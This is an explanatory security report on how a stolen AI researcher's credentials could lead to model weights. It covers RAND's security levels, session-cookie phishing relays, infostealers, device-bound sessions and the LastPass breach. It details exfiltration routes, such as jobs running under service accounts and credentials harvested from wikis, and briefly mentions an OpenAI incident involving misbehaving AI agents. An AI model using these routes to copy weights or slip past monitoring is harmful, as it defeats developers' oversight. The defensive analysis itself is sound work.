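# How far a stolen researcher's credentials reach toward AI model weights

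## What a researcher's account opens

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. A company may run thousands of processors for months to produce them, but copying them takes far less time and computing power. Someone with a copy can run the model on other machines, where the company can't see how it is used or enforce its rules. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two other things they need: the computing power to run the model, and its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which they may be able to work out from the weights.

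Researchers at companies that build AI models work with the weights every day, so the companies can't simply lock the weights up. Each researcher gets access through an account, which has a name, some means of proving identity and a set of permissions. A thief who supplies the same proof gets the same permissions. The account's reach is the set of checkpoints that someone holding it could copy, either immediately or after further steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, often with the extra data needed to resume training.

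### From the laptop to the checkpoint store

AI developers publish little about how their internal systems are laid out. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is an exception, but it covers only the research supercomputers and the controls around them. It leaves out chat, wikis and notebooks, which probably work at an AI company much as they do at other software companies.

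To find out whether last night's training run made a model better at mathematics, a researcher first unlocks her laptop with a password or fingerprint. RAND's lowest level of protection gives each employee one device that nobody else uses and locks the screen after a short idle period (its example is 60 seconds). Once unlocked, the laptop checks very little. Programs on it generally run with her permissions, including any that an intruder has planted.

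Her browser then takes her to single sign-on, a central login that opens the company's other systems. It checks a password and a second factor. At RAND's lowest grade, the second factor is usually a text message or an authentication app. One grade higher, anyone who handles the weights, or code that can read them, must use a FIDO security key, a device that holds a cryptographic key and works only with the genuine site. OpenAI handles logins with Microsoft's Entra ID, which also assesses the risk of each new session and looks for anomalous logins.

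When these checks succeed, the login service gives her browser a token. For the rest of the session, most of the systems she visits check that token instead of requiring her password and second factor again. RAND's second grade makes an exception for sensitive actions, which require her to use the security key each time, or again after a short interval, such as 60 seconds.

She looks in the chat system for a message about the run, and in the wiki for the page that gives the location of its results. Both systems check her token, and then whether she belongs to the channel or to the group that may see the page. Many companies leave most channels and pages open to all staff because a wiki is more useful when everyone can search it. The code repository, which holds the evaluation program, checks her membership in a similar way, but often through a second credential, a key or token stored on the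 laptop that lets her tools fetch code without a fresh login. Changing code can be harder than reading it. At OpenAI, for example, a change to the code behind the research infrastructure needs approval from more than one person before it goes live.

The researcher connects from the office systems to the cluster through a VPN, an encrypted connection to the research network. The VPN checks her identity and, in many set-ups, the state of her laptop before letting her in. She then opens a notebook, a web page where she can type code and see the result at once. The notebook server checks her identity when she opens it. Her code runs on a machine inside the cluster, with whatever permissions that machine or her account has there.

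A full evaluation needs more processors than a notebook has, so the researcher submits it as a job to the scheduler, the program that decides which work runs on which machines. OpenAI uses Kubernetes, a common system for this. Kubernetes checks whether her role allows her to start that kind of work in that part of the cluster. Admission policies also limit the job's privileges and network access, but neither check involves reading her code to judge its purpose.

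On the training cluster, the job often runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. The job is now subject to the cluster's network rules, which at OpenAI block all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list. When the job requests the model from the checkpoint store, the store checks whether the identity behind the request has permission to read those files. If that identity is the service account, the store doesn't check the researcher's own permissions.

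The strictest access check OpenAI describes protects the storage that holds model weights. Several people must approve access, which expires after a set time unless someone renews it. That should reduce the hours in which a stolen account can reach the weights, although a thief who takes over an account while its access is active gets that access too.

Two years later, OpenAI was still trimming permissions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed a security incident involving the company's AI agents and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, began requiring stronger isolation for jobs that run untrusted code, and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when no one is using them. It made these changes to guard against misbehaving AI systems, but many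 of them would also hinder a person with a stolen login.

### Why there are so many checkpoints, and how large they are

Training alone produces more than one file of model weights, which makes the weights harder to guard. A training job saves its whole state at regular intervals so that it can resume from a recent save when something breaks. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on saving checkpoints efficiently, cites Meta's record of 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3, or between eight and nine a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected failures of processors or machines.

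Researchers also want these saved checkpoints, including old ones, for their own work. The result of the mathematics evaluation above means little without the same test on earlier checkpoints, which shows when an ability appeared or when a run began to go wrong. To compare two runs that differ in one setting, researchers need a checkpoint from each at the same stage of training. Fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) starts from one checkpoint and produces new ones. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model, so they need access to its internals and can't do much with its answers alone.

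RAND allowed for the possibility that a company has several untracked copies of its weights on its internal network, because researchers move weights to a separate server to use them. In 2024, RAND found that frontier developers had not yet comprehensively put in place urgent measures that included gathering all copies onto a limited number of controlled and monitored systems.

In the usual method of training, each parameter (a single number among the weights) takes 2 bytes in the form the model computes with, so a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes 2.1 terabytes. A full training checkpoint is larger. Han and colleagues count 12 more bytes per parameter, which hold a more precise master copy of the weights and two running averages per weight used by the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. By the standard accounting, the master copy takes 4 of those bytes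 and the averages take 8. The total is 14 bytes per parameter, or 14.7 terabytes for the same model.

*LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for making checkpoints smaller, gives the same ratio, with a checkpoint taking at least seven times the space of the 16-bit model. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), among other sources, gives a figure of 16 bytes per parameter for memory use during training. That figure includes 2 bytes for gradients, the correction signals that the job recomputes at every step.

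A training checkpoint includes the optimizer's data, which *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls essential for a successful restart. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need that data, which makes up six-sevenths of the checkpoint, and so would have to copy out 2.1 terabytes rather than 14.7. Even the smaller figure is large enough to matter for defence. RAND based its analysis partly on the assumption that files of this size are easier to monitor than, say, a description of the architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

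A checkpoint of this size is stored as many files, called shards, because training splits the model across many processors and each one saves its own piece. The shards usually go to a remote storage system; Han and colleagues name Lustre, Ceph and Amazon S3 as examples. A job has to load all the shards to use the model, so one permission commonly covers the whole folder. When it does, splitting the checkpoint offers little protection by itself.

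While a job runs, copies of the weights also exist outside the storage system, in the memory of the machines running it. Han and colleagues propose a design that also keeps recent training state in a neighbouring machine's memory, for faster recovery. They tested it on 16 processors with models of up to 40 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of what the largest developers do now. Still, the design suggests that an inventory of storage folders can miss some copies of the weights.

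### Attackers, attack vectors and security levels

Most public discussion of weight theft uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 in the report's conclusion) and reviewed published incidents. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others came from government and the security industry. From the interviews and incidents, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker might get closer to the weights. It included a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

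The 38 vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the security system altogether, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence such as bribery or extortion. Theft of a researcher's login belongs under "Compromising Existing Credentials", where RAND counts cookies and encryption keys as credentials along with passwords. That category has four vectors:

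- Social engineering, in which the attacker tricks an employee into handing over a login or approving one. Uber's breach of 2022 began this way, and the attacker talked his way past an authentication app.
- Password brute-forcing and cracking, in which software guesses passwords, starting with the common ones.
- Exploitation of exposed credentials, where somebody has left a password or key in a document, a message or a piece of code.
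- Expanding illegitimate access, which means using a foothold in one system to obtain credentials for another.

The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector is for each of five categories of attacker. RAND asked them to assume an average technology company with ordinary defences, and to count an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps had to follow. The five security levels are based on these scores. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and a protective measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research ideas, kept the same five attacker categories.

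| Attacker category | Rough size of the operation | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access | SL3 |
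| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | SL5 |

This is organised expert judgement rather than measurement, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. SL2 and SL3 matter most for a researcher's stolen login, and the judgements about them are firmer than those about SL4 and SL5.

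SL2 leaves insider threats out of its threat model, though RAND calls them "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level." SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, and RAND notes that the same measures reduce the risk from attackers who pass as insiders or take over an employee's devices. An OC2 attacker by definition starts with no access to the organisation, but one successful phishing message may give that attacker the access of a senior member of the research team, which is the example of an insider that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat under OC3. The thief still lacks the real employee's knowledge of where things are, but can learn much of it from the wiki.

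The phishing is also cheap. RAND cites a service that gets past ordinary multifactor authentication for $400 a month, which even an amateur could afford. SL2 includes security keys to counter this, and it limits and logs access to the weights, but it still relies heavily on logins not being stolen. SL3 does more to limit the damage when one is, mainly by giving fewer people access to the weights and using interfaces that make the weights difficult to copy.

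RAND applies its levels to five environments in which weights need protection: model training, the research environment, internal deployment, the public interface through which customers use a model, and deployment on another organisation's premises. RAND uses "research environment" mainly to mean work on large models that are already trained, such as fine-tuning. The researcher in the example above spends most of her day there. This environment is hard to restrict because the work keeps changing. A researcher may run a program that was written only the day before, whereas a public interface does much the same thing for every customer.

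### Three routes to the weights

A thief with access to a researcher's account can reach the weights by reading them directly, running a job, or collecting further credentials. Different systems protect each route, so closing one may not affect the others.

An intruder with a researcher's account can open or copy the checkpoint files directly only if the storage system gives that account permission. Removing the researcher from the system's access list ends that direct access.

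A thief using a researcher's account can reach a model's weights by running a job, even if the researcher isn't on the list of people allowed to read them. The thief needs indirect read access, meaning the ability to run code, under any identity, that can open the files. The scheduler checks that the researcher may submit work, and the storage system checks that the job's service account may read the checkpoint. Both checks can pass even though nobody ever decided that the researcher should be able to copy that model.

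The thief starts looking for further credentials outside the cluster, in the chat history, wiki pages, code and shared files that the researcher's account can search. These may be passwords, keys or tokens that belong to other people or to programs. Each one gives the thief a new identity, with its own permissions on the checkpoint store and its own right to submit jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real attacks typically chain several vectors together, as the thief does here by using one credential to find another. Even an account that can't read any checkpoints may lead to them if it can search a wiki where an engineer once pasted the key to an account that can.

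## Establishing what was stolen: a password, a session, a key or the whole machine

An investigator has to find out what an intruder obtained before working out which checkpoints the intruder could have copied. A researcher's password alone may not get an intruder past the login page, but an intruder who controls her laptop can do almost anything she can do from it.

Besides the password, the main things an attacker might have stolen are a session cookie, an API token or SSH key, and control of the laptop itself, usually through malware. A session cookie is the usual form of the token that the login service gives a browser, a short piece of text that the browser stores and sends with each request. An API token is a string that a program sends instead of logging in. An SSH key is a cryptographic key, usually kept in a file, that opens a command line on a remote machine or lets a tool fetch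 code. Administrators set many of the credential lifetimes below, so they vary between companies.

| What the thief holds | What it opens | How long it works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Systems that ask for nothing else; elsewhere, only the first step of a login | Until someone changes it | A password reset |
| Session cookie | The site that issued it, and often other sites behind the same single sign-on, with no password or second factor | Hours to weeks | Expiry, or an administrator revoking the session |
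| API token or SSH key | The systems that accept it, within the permissions attached to it | Often until someone deletes it | Deleting the token, or removing the key from every system that accepts it |
| Control of the laptop | Everything above that is on the machine, plus its VPN connection and its standing as a company device | Until someone notices | Disconnecting and rebuilding the laptop, then replacing every credential it held |

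### How a fake login page captures a real session

Companies adopted one-time codes so that a stolen password would be useless by itself. An authentication app typically shows a new code every 30 seconds, which stops a thief who collects passwords today and tries them next week. A thief who also captures the current code can still log in by using it before it expires.

In July 2022, attackers sent employees of several technology companies text messages linking to copies of the companies' login pages. One target was Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites. According to Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022), the fake page sent each password to the attacker immediately and then asked for a one-time code. Cloudflare presumes that the attacker meant to enter both on the real login page before the code expired.

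Adversary-in-the-middle phishing automates this, and it takes the session as well as the password. Microsoft's *From cookie theft to BEC* (2022) describes a large campaign of this kind (BEC stands for business email compromise, or fraud from a hijacked mailbox). The attack works as follows:

1. The victim follows a link to a server that the attacker controls. The server fetches the genuine login page and relays it to her, complete with her company's logo. The only visible difference is the web address.
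2. She types her password. The relay passes it to the genuine site, which accepts it and asks for a second factor.
3. If the second factor is a code, she types it in and the relay passes that on too. If it is a push prompt, the genuine site sends the prompt to her phone, and she approves it because she really is trying to log in.
4. The genuine site issues a session cookie. It sends the cookie to the relay, which it takes to be her browser.
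5. The attacker loads the cookie into another browser and is logged in as her. Meanwhile, the relay forwards her to a genuine page, so she has little reason to suspect anything.

The code and the prompt confirmed, as designed, that the right person was logging in, but they didn't verify that she was connected directly to the right site. In several of Microsoft's cases, the stolen cookie also recorded that the user had passed multifactor authentication, so a company rule requiring it didn't keep the attacker out.

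Microsoft found that the campaign had targeted more than 10,000 organisations since September 2021, but it doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. In the fastest case, the attacker began payment fraud five minutes after stealing the session.

More recent figures show the same speed. The security company Huntress tracked one attacker from 14 July to 22 September 2026 and timed two incidents. The stolen session was in use 12 minutes after the victim reached the multifactor prompt in one, and four minutes after in the other. Help Net Security's *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed* (2026) reports 497 successful sign-ins with stolen sessions, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft 365 Token-Replay Attacks Compromise 97 Accounts at 79 Organizations* (2026) reports 97 compromised accounts. All 79 organisations were Huntress customers, according to Infosecurity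 Magazine's *Widespread Token-Spraying Attacks Target Microsoft 365 Accounts* (2026), so the attacker may well have had other victims that Huntress couldn't see.

Attackers can also use ready-made phishing kits. The Hacker News' *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (2026) attributes more than 9,000 potential session thefts to a single kit and describes 48% of the targeted email accounts as potentially compromised. The number of confirmed thefts could be much lower.

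The Microsoft and Huntress cases involved invoice and payroll fraud, and none of these reports describes an attempt to steal model weights. But a research company that relies on codes or push prompts has the same weakness.

### Why a security key stops the relay

When a researcher registers a FIDO security key with a site, the security key creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site's address. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public key. At each login, the site sends a challenge, a fresh random number. The browser adds the address of the page it is showing, and the security key signs the two together. The site uses the public key to check the signature and checks that the address is its own.

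A phishing page has the wrong address, so the browser won't let it request a signature that belongs to the genuine site, and any signature made there would contain the phishing address. The relay can pass the genuine site's challenge to the victim, but it gets nothing back that the site will accept. The protection holds even if she is fooled, because the browser compares addresses exactly and doesn't depend on her noticing a misspelling.

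In the 2022 text-message campaign, at least 76 Cloudflare employees received the messages in less than a minute, and three entered their passwords. The attacker tried those passwords on the real login page but couldn't get past the security key, which Cloudflare required for every application. Cloudflare found no compromised systems.

Similar attacks targeted Twilio, a communications company, at about the same time. Some of its employees also entered their credentials, which the attackers used to get into internal administrative tools. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) counts 209 affected customers, out of more than 270,000, and 93 affected users of Authy, its authentication app. Twilio gave security keys to all employees afterwards.

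Cloudflare also noticed its attack sooner than Twilio did. Its employees began reporting the messages within a minute, and the company had reset the leaked passwords 47 minutes later. Twilio's employees received their messages in mid-July, but the company learned of the intrusion only on 4 August and saw the last unauthorised activity on 9 August. Still, Cloudflare's logs show that the attacker's logins failed at the key, so it was mainly the key that kept the attacker out.

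A key protects only the logins that require it. If the login page also accepts a text-message code from people who have left their key at home, an attacker using a relay can ask for the code instead.

Another kind of phishing sends the victim to the genuine site. It abuses device-code login, which exists for devices that are awkward to type on, such as televisions, and which many command-line tools also offer. The device shows a short code, and the user enters it on a trusted site from another computer. Help Net Security's *MadApe phishing kit steals Microsoft 365 access* (2026) describes a kit that obtains a code from Microsoft and shows it to the victim on a page that looks like a shared document. When she enters the code on Microsoft's real site and signs in, the kit collects the tokens that Microsoft issues.

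The address is genuine, so a security key's address check doesn't stop the attack. The security company Group-IB linked the kit to 155 domains and found it deployed on 97 of them. The simplest defence is to turn off device-code login for accounts that don't need it. That may be harder for researchers than for other staff, because researchers often work on remote machines without a browser.

### Stealing the cookie after a genuine login

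Suppose a researcher goes to the right site, touches her security key and logs in. Her browser now holds a session cookie, and any malware on her laptop can copy it. The key can't prevent this because the login is already complete. The security researcher Scott Helme points out in *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that someone who replays the cookie doesn't have to defeat the password, the second factor or the passkey. An intruder used a session stolen this way to get into CircleCI, whose service builds and tests software.

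Programs called infostealers search an infected computer for cookies, saved passwords and other credentials, and send them to whoever runs the program. In a Google announcement, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) say that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system, because sophisticated malware can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies.

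Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* warns that stolen cookies continue to work after antivirus software has deleted the malware that took them. A "threat removed" alert on a researcher's laptop is therefore a reason to revoke her sessions and isn't enough to close the case.

The trade in stolen sessions is large, though the figures come mostly from companies that sell protection against it. Constella's *Google just fixed session cookie theft in Chrome* (2026) reports 51.7 million infostealer packages in 2025, up 72% in a year, and says they contain live session cookies. That figure is not a count of working sessions for sale, because one person's data can appear more than once and cookies expire.

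### Tying a session to one laptop

An ordinary session cookie works on any computer. Device Bound Session Credentials, a web standard that Google designed with Microsoft, limits how long a copied cookie works. At login, a security chip in the laptop creates a key pair whose private key can't leave the machine. The site then issues short-lived cookies, and the browser has to prove that it still has access to the private key to get a new one. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but can't renew it.

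Ackerman and colleagues announced the feature for Chrome on Windows in April 2026. They report a "significant reduction" in theft of the sessions it protects, but give no figure. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) says the feature has been on by default since May for people who use Google Workspace, the company's office software, in Chrome on Windows.

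Coverage elsewhere is patchy. Helme explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* that Google is turning the feature on gradually for Mac users. His Mac was in a comparison group for which Google had switched off the component that creates the keys, and Chrome gave no warning. In August 2026, Clubic's *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* reported that Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi hadn't announced a timetable. Microsoft has a separate system for binding sign-in tokens to devices, but its *Token Protection Deployment Guide* (2026) still lists the Apple-device version as a preview.

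When a browser doesn't support device-bound sessions, the site usually falls back to an ordinary cookie without any warning. The best public figure on how often this happens comes from Report URI, Helme's web-security service, which has offered them at every login since 1 September 2026. Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, found that 67.7% of active sessions were device-bound three weeks later. Most of Report URI's users are security professionals and developers, so an ordinary site might do worse. An AI company that issues its own laptops and requires a particular browser could do better, but it should count the bound sessions in its logs rather than assume the feature is working.

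Single sign-on leaves another gap, because a researcher's browser holds one session with the login service and usually others with the wiki, the code repository and the notebook server. Ackerman and colleagues say that Google is still developing a way to tie all of these to the same device key. Until that is available, a thief may be able to copy the wiki's cookie even if the login session is well protected.

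Device binding also works only if the right device logged in. If a phishing relay completes the login, the site treats the relay as the user's device, so companies still need security keys to stop the relay. Criminals with malware on the laptop can also still use its cookies, as SpyCloud's *What to know about Google Chrome DBSC* points out. SpyCloud sells services that detect stolen credentials and has an interest in saying so, but the point follows from the design, because the private key and the malware are both on the laptop. The thief has to keep working through that laptop, though, which gives the company's monitoring software there more chances to detect the thief.

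### Shorter sessions, device checks and a fresh touch of the key

Companies can also shorten their sessions. After its breach, Twilio made the applications behind its single sign-on refresh their tokens more often. Shorter sessions help against criminals who collect cookies to sell later, because many of the cookies will have expired before they are sold. They do little against the attackers that Huntress and Microsoft observed. If a thief starts work four minutes after the login, cutting the session from two weeks to eight hours still leaves the thief nearly eight hours.

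A managed-device check tests the computer as well as the user. The company installs management software on its laptops, and the login service rejects any machine it can't verify as one of them. Microsoft recommends such checks because the login service applies them whenever someone tries to use a stolen session cookie. The check protects the weights only if every system on the way to them enforces it, including systems that issue their own cookies.

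The Huntress campaign gives some evidence that access policies help. Over four days in September, the attacker signed in hundreds of times from one address at nearly 30 organisations. Access policies at four organisations refused 1,052 attempts from that address, and no other organisation blocked any. But such policies can check location or require multifactor authentication as well as check the device, so the figure supports access policies in general more than it supports device checks.

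The same attacker registered at least 48 computers in victims' company directories. A rule that accepts any registered device could therefore let in an attacker's own computer. The rule needs to require something users can't grant themselves, such as enrolment by the company's IT staff.

Requiring fresh authentication limits what a thief can do inside a session that is still valid. RAND's SL2 rule requires the security key for each sensitive action, or again after about 60 seconds. Sensitive actions include accessing the weights and working on code or settings that affect the system's security, and SL2 allows them only from the internal network or a VPN. Someone who has copied a researcher's session cookie can still read her messages, but can't open a checkpoint without her key.

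Malware on her laptop is harder to stop. It can wait until she touches her key for her own work, then act within the next 60 seconds. Requiring a touch for every request would prevent this, but most security keys have no screen, so she can't tell from the key which request she is approving, and malware might substitute its own request for hers. She would probably notice that her request had failed, but she might just try again.

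A program cannot touch a physical security key. A training job may run for weeks and load a checkpoint overnight after a machine fails. The company can require the researcher to touch the key again when submitting the job, but after that the job relies on its service account. RAND's rule is therefore much easier to apply to people who open checkpoint files than to the jobs they start.

### Working out what the thief had

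Login records often narrow down what was stolen. Cloudflare found attempts in which the password was correct but the security key check failed, which suggested that the attacker had only the password. To detect a replayed session, Microsoft advises looking for a session identifier that first appears when the user logs in and later appears in another country. Attackers often route their traffic through other networks to evade this check, so a familiar location doesn't rule out a stolen session.

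If the thief works through the researcher's own laptop, the login service records the usual device at the usual address. The evidence is more likely to be on the laptop, in its security software's records, or in the account's activity. For example, the researcher might not remember submitting a job that ran in her name, or opening 40 checkpoints in an afternoon. These records are useful only if the intruder couldn't alter them, and RAND's SL2 calls for a log of sensitive interactions that nobody can edit once written.

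One theft can also lead to another. At Cloudflare, the phishing page was set up to download a remote-control program after the victim entered a password and a code. None of the three employees got that far, but a victim elsewhere might lose control of the whole machine and remember only typing a password. When the evidence is unclear, it is safer to assume the larger theft. After an infostealer infection, that means treating every cookie, saved password, token and key file on the laptop as stolen.

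### What a forced sign-out leaves alive

If a researcher's session is stolen and her laptop is infected, someone should disconnect the laptop before signing her out everywhere and resetting her password. Otherwise, the malware will collect the new password and session.

Even if the laptop is clean, revoking the session at the login service doesn't always end the separate sessions at the wiki or the notebook server, which may last until they expire. Microsoft offers a feature that withdraws access in real time when a user's circumstances change, such as when she leaves the company, but it works only in applications that support it. Twilio reset passwords and also revoked the sessions in the applications connected to its login service.

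The thief may also have added a new way in. In 19 of the organisations in the Huntress campaign, the attacker erased the victim's multifactor methods and registered a new one within three hours of the first sign-in. In one case, the attacker replaced them with an authentication app on a phone less than an hour after the theft. The app keeps working after a password reset, so the attacker can go on approving logins until someone removes it. Infosecurity Magazine advises revoking sessions and resetting the password, then checking the account's registered devices, multifactor methods and inbox rules, which the attacker used to hide messages from the mailbox's owner.

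That list was written for office accounts and is too short for a researcher, whose access to the cluster often depends on credentials that the login service didn't issue and can't cancel. API tokens for the code repository and SSH keys commonly keep working after a password reset. An SSH key works until someone removes it from every machine that accepts it, and even then, a connection that is already open usually stays open until someone closes it. To cancel all these credentials, the company needs an inventory of them, which is much easier to keep beforehand than to compile during a break-in. Some companies avoid much of the problem by issuing SSH credentials that expire within hours.

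Jobs are the easiest thing to overlook. A job often runs under a service account, so resetting the researcher's password doesn't stop it. A job that the thief submitted at noon can still be reading checkpoints at midnight, even after the company has locked the researcher's account. Code in a notebook can also keep running on the cluster after the browser disconnects. The security team therefore has to list everything the account has started or scheduled since the earliest plausible time of the theft, and stop whatever the researcher doesn't recognise.

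## Two engineers' machines that led to production secrets: LastPass and CircleCI

In the second half of 2022, intruders got into two software companies, LastPass and CircleCI, through the computers of individual employees. In both cases the intruder got data that the company had encrypted, along with the keys to decrypt at least some of it. The intruders wanted customers' data, but much like a thief who has a researcher's account and wants a checkpoint, they had to turn one person's permissions into access to something better protected.

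### What it took to read LastPass's backups

LastPass makes a password manager, which keeps a customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. The key to each vault comes from a master password that LastPass never receives. The company's staff also used the product, and its engineers' work vaults held some of LastPass's most sensitive keys.

LastPass regularly backed up its customer database, including the encrypted vaults, to storage rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The fullest account of how an intruder reached those backups is the *Penalty Notice* (2025) in which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined the company. Many of its facts come from letters by LastPass's lawyers, so it isn't independent of the company's version, but it gives more dates and differs on a few points.

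Anyone who wanted to read the backups needed three keys:

| Key | What it did | Where LastPass kept it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | Let its holder download files from the backup storage | The work vaults of senior engineers |
| Storage key | Decrypted the backups | A code repository, in encrypted form |
| Decryption key | Decrypted the storage key | The work vaults of four senior engineers, and a separate system that coordinated the backups |

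### A developer's right to read code

The first intrusion began on a laptop that LastPass had issued to a software developer. LastPass never established how the intruder got in, because the intruder had hidden the traces and a scheduled operating system upgrade ran at about the same time. The laptop's security software raised no alarm because the intruder had tampered with it.

After the developer logged in as usual with a password and a second factor, the intruder used that login to enter the development environment, the systems where LastPass's programmers write and test code. The intruder needed no permissions beyond those the developer already had. TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer* quotes the company's finding: "No privilege escalation was identified or required."

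Those permissions let the intruder copy 14 of about 200 code repositories, along with documentation on how the development environment worked. The environment held no customer data, but some of the repositories contained passwords and keys in plain text, and one contained the encrypted storage key for the backups. The right to read code was the permission that mattered here, although few people would have considered it a step towards customers' passwords.

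On 11 August 2022, an AWS monitoring service raised an alert because the developer's account was trying to change access permissions, which it was not authorized to do. LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day and hired the security company Mandiant the day after that. LastPass took the laptop for analysis, began rebuilding the whole development environment, and replaced the secrets that the intruder could have read in plain text.

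LastPass believed the storage key was still safe because the intruder had only an encrypted copy, and the decryption key was kept separately in the vaults of just four people. That reasoning held as long as nobody got into any of those vaults.

### One of four people who held the decryption key

On 12 August, the day the investigation opened, an intruder broke into the home computer of one of those four engineers. *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* (Toubba, 2023), by LastPass's chief executive, confirmed that information from the first intrusion helped identify targets for the second, but the ICO says it has no evidence that the same person or group carried out both.

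Besides the engineers, the intruder could have targeted the system that coordinated backups, which also held the decryption key. Computer Weekly's *LastPass attack saw employee’s home computer hacked* quotes LastPass's explanation that the security controls around its data centres led the intruder to go after a person instead. The right person may not have been hard to find, because code repositories usually record who made each change and internal documentation often names whoever is responsible for a system.

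The engineer's computer ran Plex, a program for streaming films and music at home. It was an old version with a known flaw that let an outsider run commands on the computer. The intruder used the flaw to install a keylogger, malware that records what someone types. Two of LastPass's policies then turned a problem with a home media server into a problem for the company:

- Employees could open their work vaults from personal computers. LastPass admitted only company laptops to its internal network, through a VPN and with a second factor, but the vault was a website that opened anywhere. The keys to the backups were therefore outside the perimeter that the VPN protected.
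- Employees could link their personal and work vaults so that one master password opened both, and LastPass encouraged them to do so. The intruder could capture the password whenever the engineer opened either vault.

The vault also required a one-time code. According to LastPass, the keylogger captured the master password after the engineer had passed that check. The ICO adds that the intruder stole a trusted-device cookie, which lets a site recognise a computer that has passed this check before and skip the code. The two accounts are compatible, because the keylogger supplied the password and the cookie let the intruder use it from another computer without a code. A hardware security key might have helped as little here as it does against a stolen session cookie.

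LastPass's records show that an intruder opened the engineer's work vault on 19, 20 and 22 August. On 20 August the intruder exported everything in it, including the decryption key and an AWS access key.

LastPass had replaced its AWS access keys between 16 and 18 August while cleaning up after the first intrusion. The intruder was still downloading backups in late September, so the exported vault presumably contained the new keys. LastPass did not yet know about the second intrusion, so it is hard to blame, but replacing a key does little good if the intruder can already read the place where the new one is stored. That is a reason to check where new credentials will be stored before issuing them.

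### Copying that looked like ordinary work

The intruder now had all three keys. The ICO, citing AWS logs, puts the copying between 19 August and 22 September. LastPass's public notice, quoted in *P2023-ND-014* (2023) by the privacy regulator of Alberta, Canada (Alberta OIPC), gives a shorter period, 8 to 22 September, for the copying of five pieces of the database, which were dated from 20 August to 16 September. The ICO may be counting other files from the same storage.

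LastPass eventually replaced the storage key too, while rebuilding the development environment. The rebuild took six weeks, so if it began in mid-August, it ended in late September. Replacing the key may be why the copying stopped when it did, although the ICO doesn't draw the connection.

None of the downloads set off an alarm. LastPass had logging and alerts on throughout, but the intruder was using an engineer's valid credentials to read storage the engineer was allowed to read. AWS raised an alert on 15 October, eight weeks after the vault export, when the intruder departed from the account's normal activity by trying to gain extra permissions. The August alert had also followed an attempt to gain extra permissions. In both intrusions, LastPass's monitoring failed to detect the intruder's use of existing permissions.

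LastPass then lost another 18 days. The staff who received the October alert couldn't explain it, so they wrote to a mailing list made up of GoTo employees and one LastPass director. LastPass had recently separated from GoTo, a sister company, and nobody was sure whose job it was to investigate. LastPass's security operations team heard about the alert on 2 November, a week after the last activity the company detected.

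On 15 December, information from AWS confirmed that the intruder had taken a copy of the customer database. The stolen data included the email addresses of 1,631,410 UK customers and the encrypted vault contents of 1,216,107.

Only the vault contents stayed encrypted, because LastPass didn't have the master passwords for the intruder to steal. The ICO saw no evidence that anyone had read the vaults, but a thief with a copy can keep guessing master passwords for years. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports that the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT traced thefts of $12.38 million from LastPass users over two days in December 2024. If he is right that the stolen vaults were the source, some customers lost money more than two years after the intruder copied the vaults, and changing the keys to the backups couldn't have protected them.

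### The fine, and what LastPass changed

The ICO fined LastPass £1,228,283. It faulted the company for the two policies above, on personal computers and linked vaults, not for the flaw in Plex. It accepted that changing these policies would not have guaranteed a different result. The developer in the first intrusion was already using a company laptop. Even if the engineer's vaults had been separate, the intruder could have waited, undetected, until the engineer typed the work password. But each change would have made the attack slower or less likely to succeed.

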